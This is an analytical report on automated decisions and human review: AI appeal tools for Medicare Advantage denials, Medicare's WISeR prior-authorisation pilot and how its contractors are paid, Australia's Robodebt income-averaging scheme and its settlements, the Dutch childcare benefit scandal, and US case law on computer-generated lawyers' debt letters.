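A high success rate would not show that these tools work, because insurers reversed about four out of five appealed Medicare Advantage denials in 2024. A company could advertise that 80 per cent of its customers win even if its letters made no difference. A proper test would offer the tool to a random half of people with recent denials, then compare how many in each half got the care they had been denied. It should count everyone, including those who never appealed, because the tool's main benefit may be that more people appeal.

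If many more people appeal, the overturn rate may fall even as more patients win. Suppose AI tools doubled the number of appeals per 1,000 denials from 115 to 230, and insurers reversed only 40 per cent of the extra ones. Then 139 patients would win instead of 93, but the overturn rate would drop from 81 to about 60 per cent. An insurer might cite that drop as proof that its decisions had improved.

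More appeals also mean more work for reviewers. Insurers may respond by using software to read the appeal letters, and the insurer's program would then be answering letters written by the patient's. That could be quick and harmless when only a document is missing, but if the two sides disagree about whether the patient can safely go home, no person would have considered the question.

### What people want from a reviewer

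Most studies find that people consider decisions made by humans fairer than fully automated ones. There is less evidence that people consider the usual compromise, in which a person works with a machine, fairer than full automation. Two experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness between a fully automated process and one in which a person supervised the algorithm.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied what people value in the reviewer. They interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then ran an online experiment with 223 participants. Each participant read about a city that used either a fully automated system or a person working with one to find illegal holiday lets. They also varied whether the system used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public.

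Participants rated the combination of person and machine as more able and more benevolent, and perhaps as having more integrity. The type of model and the source of the data made no clear difference by themselves. People who thought the decision-maker had more ability and integrity also thought the process was fairer, but the researchers did not find the same link for benevolence. If this carries over to insurance, patients may care more about a reviewer's competence and honesty than about kindness. But a hypothetical fine for a holiday flat is very different from losing a bed in a nursing facility, and sick people may want kindness more than these participants did.

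The result gives some indirect support to the idea that members value a promise of human review, which underlies the Lokken plaintiffs' claim for damages, although it doesn't measure how much members would pay for it. It also shows why insurers might make the promise too readily. The participants judged a description of a process, and an insurer can describe a doctor's involvement in the same words whether the doctor spends an hour or a second on the file.

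## WISeR: Medicare pays contractors to review treatment with AI

Original Medicare, the traditional government-run programme, rarely required prior authorisation before 2026. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) describes a retired carpenter in Washington state who chose it to avoid fights over approval, then learned that a private AI company would screen his spinal injection. The injection falls under WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot that began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is scheduled to run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, assigned a technology company to each state.

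The pilot started with 13 services that CMS considers low-value or prone to fraud or waste. Noridian's *WISeR Model* lists the services for Arizona and Washington, which include epidural steroid injections, fusion of the neck vertebrae and nerve stimulators for sleep apnoea. In April CMS postponed two further services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure for spinal stenosis, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

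There is a reasonable case for checking some of this care. An unnecessary spine operation can injure the patient, and Original Medicare pays for each service, which can encourage doctors to order unnecessary ones. AcademyHealth and Yaver (2026) acknowledge the argument about payment in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, although they think the pilot has gone badly.

### What the software may decide

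Contractors may use AI to process requests. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to carry out a medical review and confirm that a request fails Medicare's coverage criteria before the contractor refuses it. The guide sets no such condition for approvals, so software can apparently grant them alone.

A contractor can also dismiss a request, without considering medical need, because of a wrong Medicare number or missing billing details. The clinic then has to submit a new request. A dismissal is not formally a refusal, so the rule about clinicians does not clearly cover it, although the patient waits either way.

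### One request for an injection

Suppose a clinic in Oklahoma asks for approval to give a man an epidural injection. CMS expects the contractor to answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger his life or health. If the contractor approves, the clinic has 120 days to give the injection, and Medicare will normally pay.

If the contractor refuses a request, it must send the clinic a detailed explanation, with a copy to the patient. The clinic can resubmit the request with better records as often as it likes. It can also ask to discuss a resubmission with one of the contractor's clinicians who has expertise in the condition. The guide does not require this clinician to be new to the case.

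The man cannot appeal the refusal itself. Someone must first give him the injection and bill Medicare. The regional claims processor will then deny the claim, and he can appeal that denial through Medicare's ordinary process. The clinic risks more than the price of the injection because, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, Medicare pays for associated services only if the contractor approves the main one. If the clinic won't take that risk and the man can't pay, he will have no denied claim to appeal.

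A clinic can instead skip the request, treat the patient and let the contractor review the bill before Medicare pays. The clinic has 45 days to send the medical records once the contractor asks for them. Skipping the request avoids the wait for approval but leaves the clinic unsure whether it will be paid.

From July 2026 contractors could exempt clinics with at least ten requests and an approval rate of at least 90 per cent. This is a sensible way to cut needless checks, but the approval rate depends on the contractor's own decisions, so a contractor that wrongly refuses many requests will also exempt fewer clinics.

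BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* reports that a man named Magnuson was refused an epidural three times, although his doctors supplied more documents, and then learned that AI had made the decision. Under the rules, a clinician should have reviewed all three refusals. Perhaps one did and agreed with the software each time, but Magnuson had no easy way to check. The guide does not list the clinician's name among the things a refusal letter must contain.

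### What a refusal earns

Contractors earn nothing for an approval. For a refusal that lasts, CMS starts with a regional benchmark, its average spending when patients in the area received that service. It reduces the benchmark by the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the contractor did not produce those savings. The contractor gets 25 per cent of the rest, adjusted for quality:

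payment = benchmark × (1 − 2025 denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The quality multiplier depends on a score for accuracy, timeliness and similar measures. A contractor gets full payment if it scores 85 per cent or more, 95 per cent of the payment if it scores from 60 to 84 per cent, and 90 per cent if it scores lower.

For a hypothetical service with a benchmark of $2,000 and a 2025 denial rate of 10 per cent, the contractor earns $450 for each lasting refusal at full quality and $405 at the lowest quality. It loses that payment if the clinic wins on resubmission within 120 days, or if the patient or clinic wins an appeal. It pays no extra fine for having been wrong, so it ends up roughly where it would have been if it had approved the request, minus the cost of the reviews.

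Suppose the contractor wrongly refuses 100 requests. If people appealed and won as often as in Medicare Advantage in 2024, appeals would overturn about nine of the refusals, and the contractor would keep $40,950. Resubmitting is easier than appealing, so suppose instead that clinics get 60 of the refusals reversed by resubmitting. The contractor would still keep $18,000. If each review costs it $50 of a clinician's time, the 100 original reviews and 60 repeat reviews cost $8,000, which leaves $10,000 for refusing care that Medicare should have covered.

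The reduction for poor quality could be a stronger deterrent, because it applies to all of a contractor's payments, including those for correct refusals:

| Correct refusals | Lasting wrong refusals | Quality multiplier | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | $450,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% | $445,500 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 90% | $486,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | $495,000 |

With 100 lasting wrong refusals, the contractor loses slightly if its score falls to the lowest band. Once there is more than about one lasting wrong refusal for every nine correct refusals, the contractor gains even at that score. If the audits miss the errors, as in the last row, it receives full payment for every wrong refusal.

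The number of people who contest refusals matters here too. For 200 wrong refusals to stand, a contractor would have to make 500 if clinics got 60 per cent of them reversed, but only about 220 if people got 9 per cent reversed. Auditors are more likely to notice 500 wrong refusals than 220.

So when few people appeal, the company still has an incentive to refuse requests, even though it loses the payment if an appeal succeeds. The incentive is larger for more expensive services. On the same assumptions, refusing a $300 injection earns $67.50, which the cost of two clinical reviews could use up, while refusing a $20,000 implant earns $4,500. This incentive may lead to refusals of necessary care without anyone at the company intending it, if managers put off fixing software that sends too many borderline requests towards refusal.

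CMS defends the design in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, noting that a contractor gets only one payment per patient for a service, however often the clinic resubmits, and must cover the cost of every review. This discourages careless refusals of cheap services. CMS also says it audits decisions regularly and can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot. Removal would cost a company far more than the 10 per cent reduction, so the threat might well be enough to deter wrong refusals, provided CMS finds the ones that nobody contests.

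### What the released records contain

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 others in October. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors during the first three months:

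- **Genzeon, New Jersey.** On 6 February CMS counted 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes.
- **Zyter, Arizona.** On 27 February CMS wrote that Zyter had sent no determination letters to clinics or patients. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month after the others, that the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review, and that it was meeting deadlines as of 28 February.
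- **Virtix Health, Washington.** On 17 March CMS raised complaints about blank or incomplete letters, and questioned whether the pattern of denials followed its guidance.
- **Innovaccer, Ohio.** Its online portal missed its opening date of 5 January and then an extended deadline of 5 February. CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened to withhold payment.

The October release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer to these letters. But the September records show that, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready.

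A clinic can't effectively challenge a refusal when the letter gives no reason for it. It can resubmit the request as many times as it likes, but this is of little use if it doesn't know whether the contractor wanted a scan, a record of earlier treatment or a corrected code.

The September records also include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. We can't tell from these counts how many refusals were wrong. Contractors may also refuse requests for technical errors, and a clinic that resubmits several times can receive several refusals for one patient.

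Approval figures from Texas do not show whether clinicians there simply accept what the software suggests. EFF's complaint cites a Washington Post analysis, summarised by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), which found that 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84 per cent after human review. If the first figure is what the software approved alone, clinicians then approved 22 of the remaining 38 in every 100, so they were not just signing whatever it suggested. If the second figure includes resubmissions, clinicians may have agreed to the refusals at first and changed their minds when more documents arrived. The complaint also compares the 84 per cent with a national approval rate of 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage, but this comparison is weak because WISeR covers only services that CMS had picked out as doubtful.

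### Harm to patients, and AI's part in it

Some patients waited in pain. Staff who answered a feedback form about Innovaccer described patients crying because they had heard nothing about their procedures. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, spent ten hours on the road for one quarterly injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval. A New Jersey doctor told Tahir that one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time approval came.

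The fullest account of delay is an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. The hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval, and that they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. Hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses a procedure, so they have a stake in the findings, and 16 hospitals in one state cannot represent the whole pilot. But weeks of waiting are hard to explain under a three-day limit unless clinics were resubmitting repeatedly or the contractor was late.

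None of this shows how many patients permanently lost care they needed, or how many avoided a procedure that would not have helped them. CMS said before the launch that it would monitor hospitalisations and deaths, according to Federal Budget IQ. Comparing those figures with figures from similar states outside the pilot would help, especially alongside an independent review of a random sample of refusals. In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS to release more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

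It is even less clear how much AI contributed to the failures. Unsent letters and a portal that doesn't open are ordinary faults of a rushed project, and Innovaccer's automatic approvals favoured patients. AI may have contributed to Virtix's refusals, but so may strict clinicians, poor paperwork or being paid for refusals. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know what the software recommended in each case, what the clinician decided and which documents the clinician opened. EFF asked CMS for tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but says that how the algorithms work is still largely unknown.

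### Who decides, according to Congress's auditor

In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. One of its reasons was that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the contractors. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance and left coverage rules unchanged.

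The regional processors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the contractor's answer. GAO therefore looked at who decides in practice, much as the EU's Court of Justice did when it treated a credit score as the decision. Authority passed from private companies that Medicare pays for the cost of their reviews to private companies that it pays for refusals. GAO thought this difference in payment, together with the new technology, could change the outcome of claims. It did not find that any refusal was wrong, and it said the pilot's effects in practice were still unclear.

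The finding allowed opponents to use a special procedure for repealing rules. In July the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal resolution from Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat. In June, though, the House Appropriations Committee, which Republicans control, had backed a spending bill with a ban on using federal money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026 and leaves the pilot running until at least then. The next spending bill could end the pilot, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

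The outcome matters beyond these 13 services because a June 2025 CMS planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A late decision on any of those could do much more harm than a late decision on a routine injection.

### What the law asks of the clinician

WISeR is one of several American schemes that require a clinician to be involved in each denial. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical need. It does not apply to Original Medicare. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers such as UnitedHealth to have a suitable clinician review any denial based on medical need before they issue it.

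| | WISeR | California's SB 1120 | Medicare Advantage rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A licensed clinician or clinical reviewer | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issue | A physician or other professional with expertise suited to the service |
| Evidence | The request and records, judged by Medicare's coverage criteria | The treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | The patient's history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes |
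| Minimum time | None | None | None |
| Independence | None required at first review | Reviewer may work for the insurer | Reviewer may work for the insurer, but somebody else must decide the appeal |

All three address evidence, but California's law is the most useful to patients because it requires the reviewer to consider the individual and forbids software to rely solely on group data. Still, a duty to consider a patient's record is hard to enforce if nobody knows whether the reviewer opened it. WISeR contractors must send the regional processor a log of each medical review they do after treatment. If CMS required the same log for refusals before treatment, including a list of the documents the clinician opened, auditors could check for rubber-stamping. An older California rule, which could have helped Magnuson's doctors, requires an insurer's denial to give the treating doctor the name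 and telephone number of the professional responsible.

The schemes set deadlines for an answer, but none sets a minimum time for the review. The deadlines protect patients from delay but also put pressure on reviewers to finish quickly. A minimum time would be easy to evade, so its absence matters less than the lack of records.

WISeR is weakest on independence because its contractors earn money only when they deny coverage, however careful and well qualified their clinicians may be. Elsewhere, the law generally restricts paying reviewers according to their coverage decisions, and the *CMS Payment Model Navigator* describes the pilot as a departure from this. Federal rules for private Medicaid plans, for example, forbid paying individual or company reviewers in a way that encourages them to deny necessary care.

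CMS could pay contractors a fee for each review, whatever the result. The fee alone would give them little reason to look for waste, and they could profit by rushing. Independent doctors could therefore check a random sample of both approvals and refusals, and CMS could deduct money for mistakes in either, so that contractors have a financial reason to approve needed injections and refuse useless ones.

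## Robodebt: successful appeals that did not change the practice

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, soon known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments from people it said it had overpaid. Hundreds of them appealed to a tribunal and won, some because the tribunal member found the method itself unlawful. The Department of Human Services kept using the method on everyone else. Without a legal basis, it claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court ruling that approved the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Justice Beach, 2026).

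Robodebt's software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. It used no machine learning. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same averaging mistake, and staff ran the process by hand for the first year. The online version started in July 2016.

### What staff had checked before

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight. But the tax office gets its income figures from employers once a year, so its records don't show when in the year someone earned the money. The department had compared the tax office's figures with its own long before Robodebt. When they disagreed, staff reviewed the mismatch and could ask the employer for payroll records.

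Staff did average yearly incomes even then, but rarely. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the earnings were regular. Averaging works well in that situation because it gives the correct figure for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight.

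The new scheme targeted 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years, according to the Commission's report, as reproduced by the advocacy site Self-Employed Australia. That was too many to review by hand, so the department dropped the manual review, left recipients to find their payroll records, and averaged the income of anyone who didn't. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

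Officials had good reason to expect errors. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with those staff had calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent differed. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

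### How averaging created a debt

Suppose Daniel, who is single and has no children, earns A$1,300 a fortnight from July to December 2012 and then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, he earns nothing, reports no earnings and correctly receives the full unemployment benefit, then just under A$500 a fortnight.

The tax office's figure for the year is A$16,900. Divided by 26, that is A$650 a fortnight, so the software assumes he was earning A$650 throughout his months on benefit. The income test for 2012–13 then works like this:

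| Part of the assumed fortnightly income | Amount | Cut in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| First A$62, which is exempt | A$62 | A$0 |
| From A$62 to A$250, at 50 cents in the dollar | A$188 | A$94 |
| From A$250 to A$650, at 60 cents in the dollar | A$400 | A$240 |
| Total | A$650 | A$334 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$4,342, about two-thirds of the benefit Daniel received. The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty. He had reported honestly every fortnight, and the tax office's figure was also correct.

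Averaging can also miss a real debt. A woman who is on benefit all year and earns A$400 every second fortnight should lose A$184 of benefit in each of those fortnights, an average of A$92 a fortnight. Averaging treats her as earning A$200 every fortnight and cuts her benefit by only A$69. The 95 per cent figure from 2014 therefore measures how often the method gave a different answer, and some of those debts may have been too small.

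### Recipients had to disprove the debt

Ordinarily, a government that says someone owes it money has to prove the debt. Under Robodebt, the department told people by letter that their income figures did not match and asked them to explain the difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the department calculated a debt from their average income. It could then take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

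Daniel might get his letter in 2016 and need payslips from 2012, perhaps from a firm that had since closed. In 2016 Parliament also abolished the six-year limit on recovering such debts. In a 2015 trial, about 60 per cent of recipients had not responded to the department, far above the share assumed in the budget. Some may have moved house or been too ill to reply. A failure to respond was not evidence of what someone had earned in a given fortnight.

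About 80 per cent of the letters the department sent in late 2016 ended in a debt. This figure does not show how accurate the scheme was, because Daniel's false debt would have counted among the 80 per cent. The department was therefore wrong to cite it in the scheme's defence, and critics were wrong to call the remaining 20 per cent an error rate.

After a wave of bad publicity in early 2017, the minister had some of the automation removed, and staff had to complete a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. But the calculation stayed the same, and from the 2017–18 financial year onwards the department still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts. The manual step could not make these debts lawful, because the staff's job was to apply the same method.

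### The department lost, paid up and carried on

Anyone with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for free. A tribunal member looked at the facts and the law afresh and could replace the department's decision. This was much closer to real human review than the department's manual step, and it often worked for the people who used it.

On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its appeals branch, later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the decision was correct, but she had never read it. The New Daily (2023) reported that she told the Royal Commission her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. But staff had already picked out and summarised the Robodebt cases. Bundy sent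 those summaries to the department's chief lawyer in April 2017 and an updated version, which included the March ruling, in May.

The Canberra Times reported that the Commission counted 431 cases in which tribunal members were not satisfied with averaged debts and 114 in which they accepted averaging. About 79 per cent of these decisions went against the method, but all 545 together covered only about one in 800 of the people with unlawful debts. As with the insurance denials, that rate alone is weak evidence about the cases nobody appealed.

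We learn much more from the tribunal members' reasons. If a member cancels a debt because Daniel has found his old payslips, the ruling affects only Daniel, but a ruling that a yearly average cannot prove what anybody earned in a fortnight applies to every debt that rests on an average. The department needed to read only one such ruling to see that the whole scheme was in doubt. The 114 decisions that went the other way did little to remove that doubt, since the Commission found that they were made without considering the relevant parts of the law.

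The department could continue the practice because a tribunal ruling settles only the case in front of it. If the department disagreed with a ruling, it needed to appeal and get the question settled. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier and perhaps to a court, where the arguments would have become public. First-tier rulings on social security were generally unpublished, so the next person with a Robodebt could not easily find out that others had won on the same ground.

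It is less clear whether anyone planned this. The Commission blamed a culture in which officials did not think critically about challenges to the scheme. In early 2018 the department's new head did ask about a ruling by the law professor Terry Carney: "Did we make an error?" The department's chief lawyer replied that it had not, because it had relied on the information available at the time. The Commission rejected this defence because even the best available information may be too weak to prove a debt.

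Other people who might have stopped the scheme depended on the department for information. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with supervisors and then wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, without success. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked about the scheme's legality that year, officials at Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice. They later handed it over, along with an explanation that the Commission called dishonest. The Ombudsman's report then included an official assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments quoted the report in their defence.

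### How a court case ended the scheme

As in Arkansas, only litigation forced a change. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. An agency that gives a challenger what she wants can argue that the court has nothing left to decide, and so avoid a ruling that would help everyone else. The Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid such a ruling.

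Deanna Amato brought a second case in June 2019. The Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, gave an opinion on averaging in September, and the government's barrister then advised that it had no arguable defence to her claim. On 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Later that month, 32 months after the tribunal ruling that nobody had appealed, the court declared with the government's consent that Amato's debt was not valid.

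### Refunds and two settlements

The government began refunding people in 2020 and cancelled their remaining debts. A class action, filed on the day of the minister's announcement, led to a settlement of A$112 million in June 2021. The settlement covered interest on the money the government had taken and the lawyers' costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

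The Royal Commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, made public thousands of documents about what officials had known. Two members of the class action used them to try to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million to run the payment process.

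About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment:

- **Fixed payment.** People from whom the government took money on a purely averaged debt get A$1,750 without having to prove anything further. So do those whose recalculated debt was smaller than the amount taken. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss.
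- **Individual assessment.** People can claim up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, and further sums for other losses. They need to supply evidence.

If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, relatives who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death can also claim. People who answered a letter with payslips get nothing, because the department never raised an averaged debt against them.

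One person objected that victims in severe hardship often had no medical records to submit because they could not afford a doctor. Recipients must again find old documents, this time to show how the false debt harmed them. Beach considered the requirements proportionate because the fund is limited and people's losses vary. That seems reasonable, but the requirements are also a consequence of waiting so long to compensate people.

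Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. Individual payments are due to start in mid-2028, almost thirteen years after the scheme began. The administrator estimated its costs at A$56.9 million, or about A$455 for each person who registered.

The total cost depends on what is counted. The Commission put the scheme's running and winding-up costs at A$971 million and its savings at A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The budget had forecast savings of A$4.77 billion. The New Daily gives a cost of more than A$2.4 billion. That figure is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and both settlements, so it probably includes roughly A$1 billion that people never owed and the government never collected.

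### The Dutch had to reconstruct the reasons

Repair is much harder when the records don't show who was wronged. The Dutch tax authority spent years demanding that parents repay childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. For part of that time it used a self-learning risk model to help choose which applications staff would check. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged.

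Australia could find most of its victims in its own database, because each debt record showed whether the department had used averaging and how much it had collected. It could then calculate refunds without asking them for information. The Dutch authority had no such marker. Whether it had wronged a parent depended on why an official had stopped the payments, which was often unclear from the files. Parents therefore had to come forward, and caseworkers had to piece together years of letters, payments and phone notes for each family.

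Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by 2025, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. In 2020 the government set aside about €500 million for the recovery operation, but the expected cost later passed €7 billion. Much of that is compensation, and Dutch families often lost far more than Daniel would have, so missing reasons explain only part of the cost. They also help explain the delay, because officials still had to work out who qualified for the flat €30,000 that was meant to reach parents quickly. The same difference appeared on a smaller scale in Australia's settlement, where people waited months for a fixed sum and about two years for an assessment of individual harm.

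### Correcting a case and correcting the practice

If the tribunal had cancelled Daniel's debt, it would have corrected only his case. To correct the practice, somebody at the department would also have had to record why he won, notice that the same reason applied to others, stop using the calculation and find the people who had already paid.

The department recorded some of its losses, but a list of tribunal rulings leaves out the cases an agency settles. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that up to 81 per cent of benefit cases settle when they reach a second tribunal review. Services Australia, which took over from the Department of Human Services, did not generally track why. Cases may have settled because the agency explained its decisions better at that stage or because recipients found better evidence, but nobody would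 know if many settled because the agency had used a bad method.

The Ombudsman wants agencies to give their senior managers quarterly figures on reversals and settlements, along with the themes behind them. The themes matter more than the totals, because a manager who sees only a total of 40 reversals can't tell whether 40 people sent in late documents or tribunal members rejected the same calculation 40 times. Even a crude code for each case, such as "new evidence", "wrong data" or "unlawful method", would show the difference. A single case coded "unlawful method" should go to a senior lawyer that week.

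Targets for reducing open appeals can also distract an agency from changing the practice that people are appealing against. Comcare, which handles injury claims by federal workers, halved its open tribunal cases from 805 to 397 in three and a half years, and the Ombudsman praised its strategy. Injured workers probably got answers sooner, but an agency can meet such a target just by settling with everyone who appeals.

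Somebody must also have the power to suspend the system. Bundy could hardly have halted a savings measure that Cabinet had approved, and the minister in 2017 believed that Cabinet's decision bound him too. Stopping was technically possible, since the department suspended averaging for some unfinished reviews between February and August that year. Parliament could require an agency either to appeal in time or to stop using a method when a tribunal rejects it as unlawful. Tribunal members will sometimes disagree with one another, as they did over averaging, and an agency can't redesign its work after every loss. But it could stop collecting the disputed debts while its appeal is pending, which would delay collection by a few months if it won. Under Robodebt, people whose debts were false went on paying for more than two and a half years after the March 2017 ruling.

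The records an agency needs to explain a decision also let it trace the other people affected. The department was able to identify averaged debts in 2020, so it could probably have done so in 2017. It could then have written to everyone who had paid, including those who had never suspected a mistake.

### What Australian law requires in 2026

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials tell senior staff about significant tribunal rulings. This would not have been enough in 2017, because the chief lawyer already had the summaries. The Commission also recommended publishing first-tier rulings that reach important legal conclusions. This could do more, because people with the same kind of debt could then use the rulings without the department's help.

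The Commission also asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review and the rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It suggested a body to audit such systems for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. That list does not expressly include lawfulness, although Robodebt's main defect was that it was unlawful. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

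Three years later, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and in July 2026 it again announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. These descriptions may help researchers and journalists, but the requirement doesn't entitle Daniel to an explanation of his own debt.

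The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), advice for officials who commission new laws, states that a system needs express legal authority to make decisions under legislation. This is sensible, but it would not have prevented Robodebt, because social security law already allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions. The problem was that the law did not let anyone invent a person's fortnightly income, whether by hand or by computer.

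In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would make agencies disclose where they use automation, let staff override high-risk decisions and give people a right to fast review. A news report on the website of Kate Chaney MP (2026) said the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards. The bill responds partly to a newer case. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that for most of a year an automated tool determined how much home support older Australians received, and assessors could not change a result they believed was wrong. After complaints and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to allow changes only where the result is "clearly incorrect".

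An override would help an older person whose assessor can see that the tool has got her needs wrong. It would have helped less with Robodebt, because each debt looked plausible to staff who accepted the method. Robodebt's victims already had a right to independent review, and many of those who used it won, but they had no way to make the department apply those rulings to anyone else.

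## Lawyers' letters and court papers drafted by AI

Private creditors were sending debt letters by computer long before Robodebt. Some of these letters carry a lawyer's name, which suggests that a lawyer has looked at the debt and may sue. American courts have been deciding when that suggestion is false for more than thirty years, and much of their reasoning also applies to letters that a language model writes.

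### A lawyer's name on a million letters

The federal appeals court for New York and nearby states (the Second Circuit) heard *Clomon v. Jackson* in 1993. A collection agency had sent Clomon six form letters about a $9.42 debt, five of them on the letterhead of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time as the agency's general counsel. A computerized system printed each letter, folded it and put it in an envelope, and no employee looked at a debtor's file until the debtor replied. The agency wrote to a million people a year, according to Whittemore's case brief, *Clomon v. Jackson*, so even a full-time lawyer would have had only about seven seconds for each person.

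The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors from falsely implying that a letter is from an attorney. Jackson was an attorney and had approved the wording, but the judges held that his signature implied he had formed an opinion about the particular debtor's case, which he had not. Courts call what was missing "meaningful attorney involvement". They test for it by asking what information the lawyer reviewed, how long the lawyer spent on the file, and whether deciding to send the letter involved any legal judgement. A client's word that a debt is overdue is not enough, as the Second Circuit repeated in *Felberbaum v Mandarich Law Grp*.

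Collectors dislike the doctrine, and the collection lawyer Narita argues in *Why the Meaningful Involvement Doctrine Should Not Exist Under the FDCPA* that courts have turned a narrow ban on impersonating lawyers into a duty to review files, which the Act never mentions. He has a point about the text, but people who get a lawyer's letter mostly want to know whether a lawyer thinks they would lose in court, and a letterhead can mislead them about that even when the lawyer is real.

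A firm can avoid the problem by disclosing that no attorney has reviewed the account. In *Greco v. Trauner, Cohen & Thomas* (2005), the Second Circuit approved a letter stating that "no attorney with this firm has personally reviewed" the recipient's account. Six years later, the Third Circuit rejected a similar disclaimer because of its placement. insideARM's *Circuit Court Ruling to Impact Collection Letters* explains that the disclaimer in Greco was in the main text on the front of the letter, while the later one was on the back. insideARM also reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has accepted a conspicuous disclaimer.

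The disclaimer makes the letter more honest but doesn't correct any errors in it. If the claimed debt is wrong, the recipient still has to find that out and object, and the firm can keep sending letters that nobody at the firm has read.

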